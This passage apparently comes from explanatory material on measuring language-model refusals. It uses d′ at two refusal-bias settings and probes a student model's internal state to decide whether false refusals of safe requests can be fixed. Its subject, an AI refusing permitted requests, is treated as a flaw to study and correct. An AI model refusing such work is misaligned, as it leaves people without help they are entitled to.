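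For a model that only answers in text, the developer can run the same requests at two settings of a refusal bias and compare d′. Jain and colleagues' model with one marker had a d′ of 2.4 at one setting and 2.3 at the other, so its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones barely changed. If false refusals are still too common at every acceptable miss rate, adjusting the bias further will not help.

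A classifier trained on the student's internal state can then help us choose a remedy. If the classifier does much better than the student's best cut-off on requests the classifier has not seen, the student's internal state contains the information needed to tell safe from unsafe, and a modest amount of training on reliable labels may teach the student to use it. If the classifier does no better, the student probably needs new training examples that show the difference between safe and unsafe requests more clearly.
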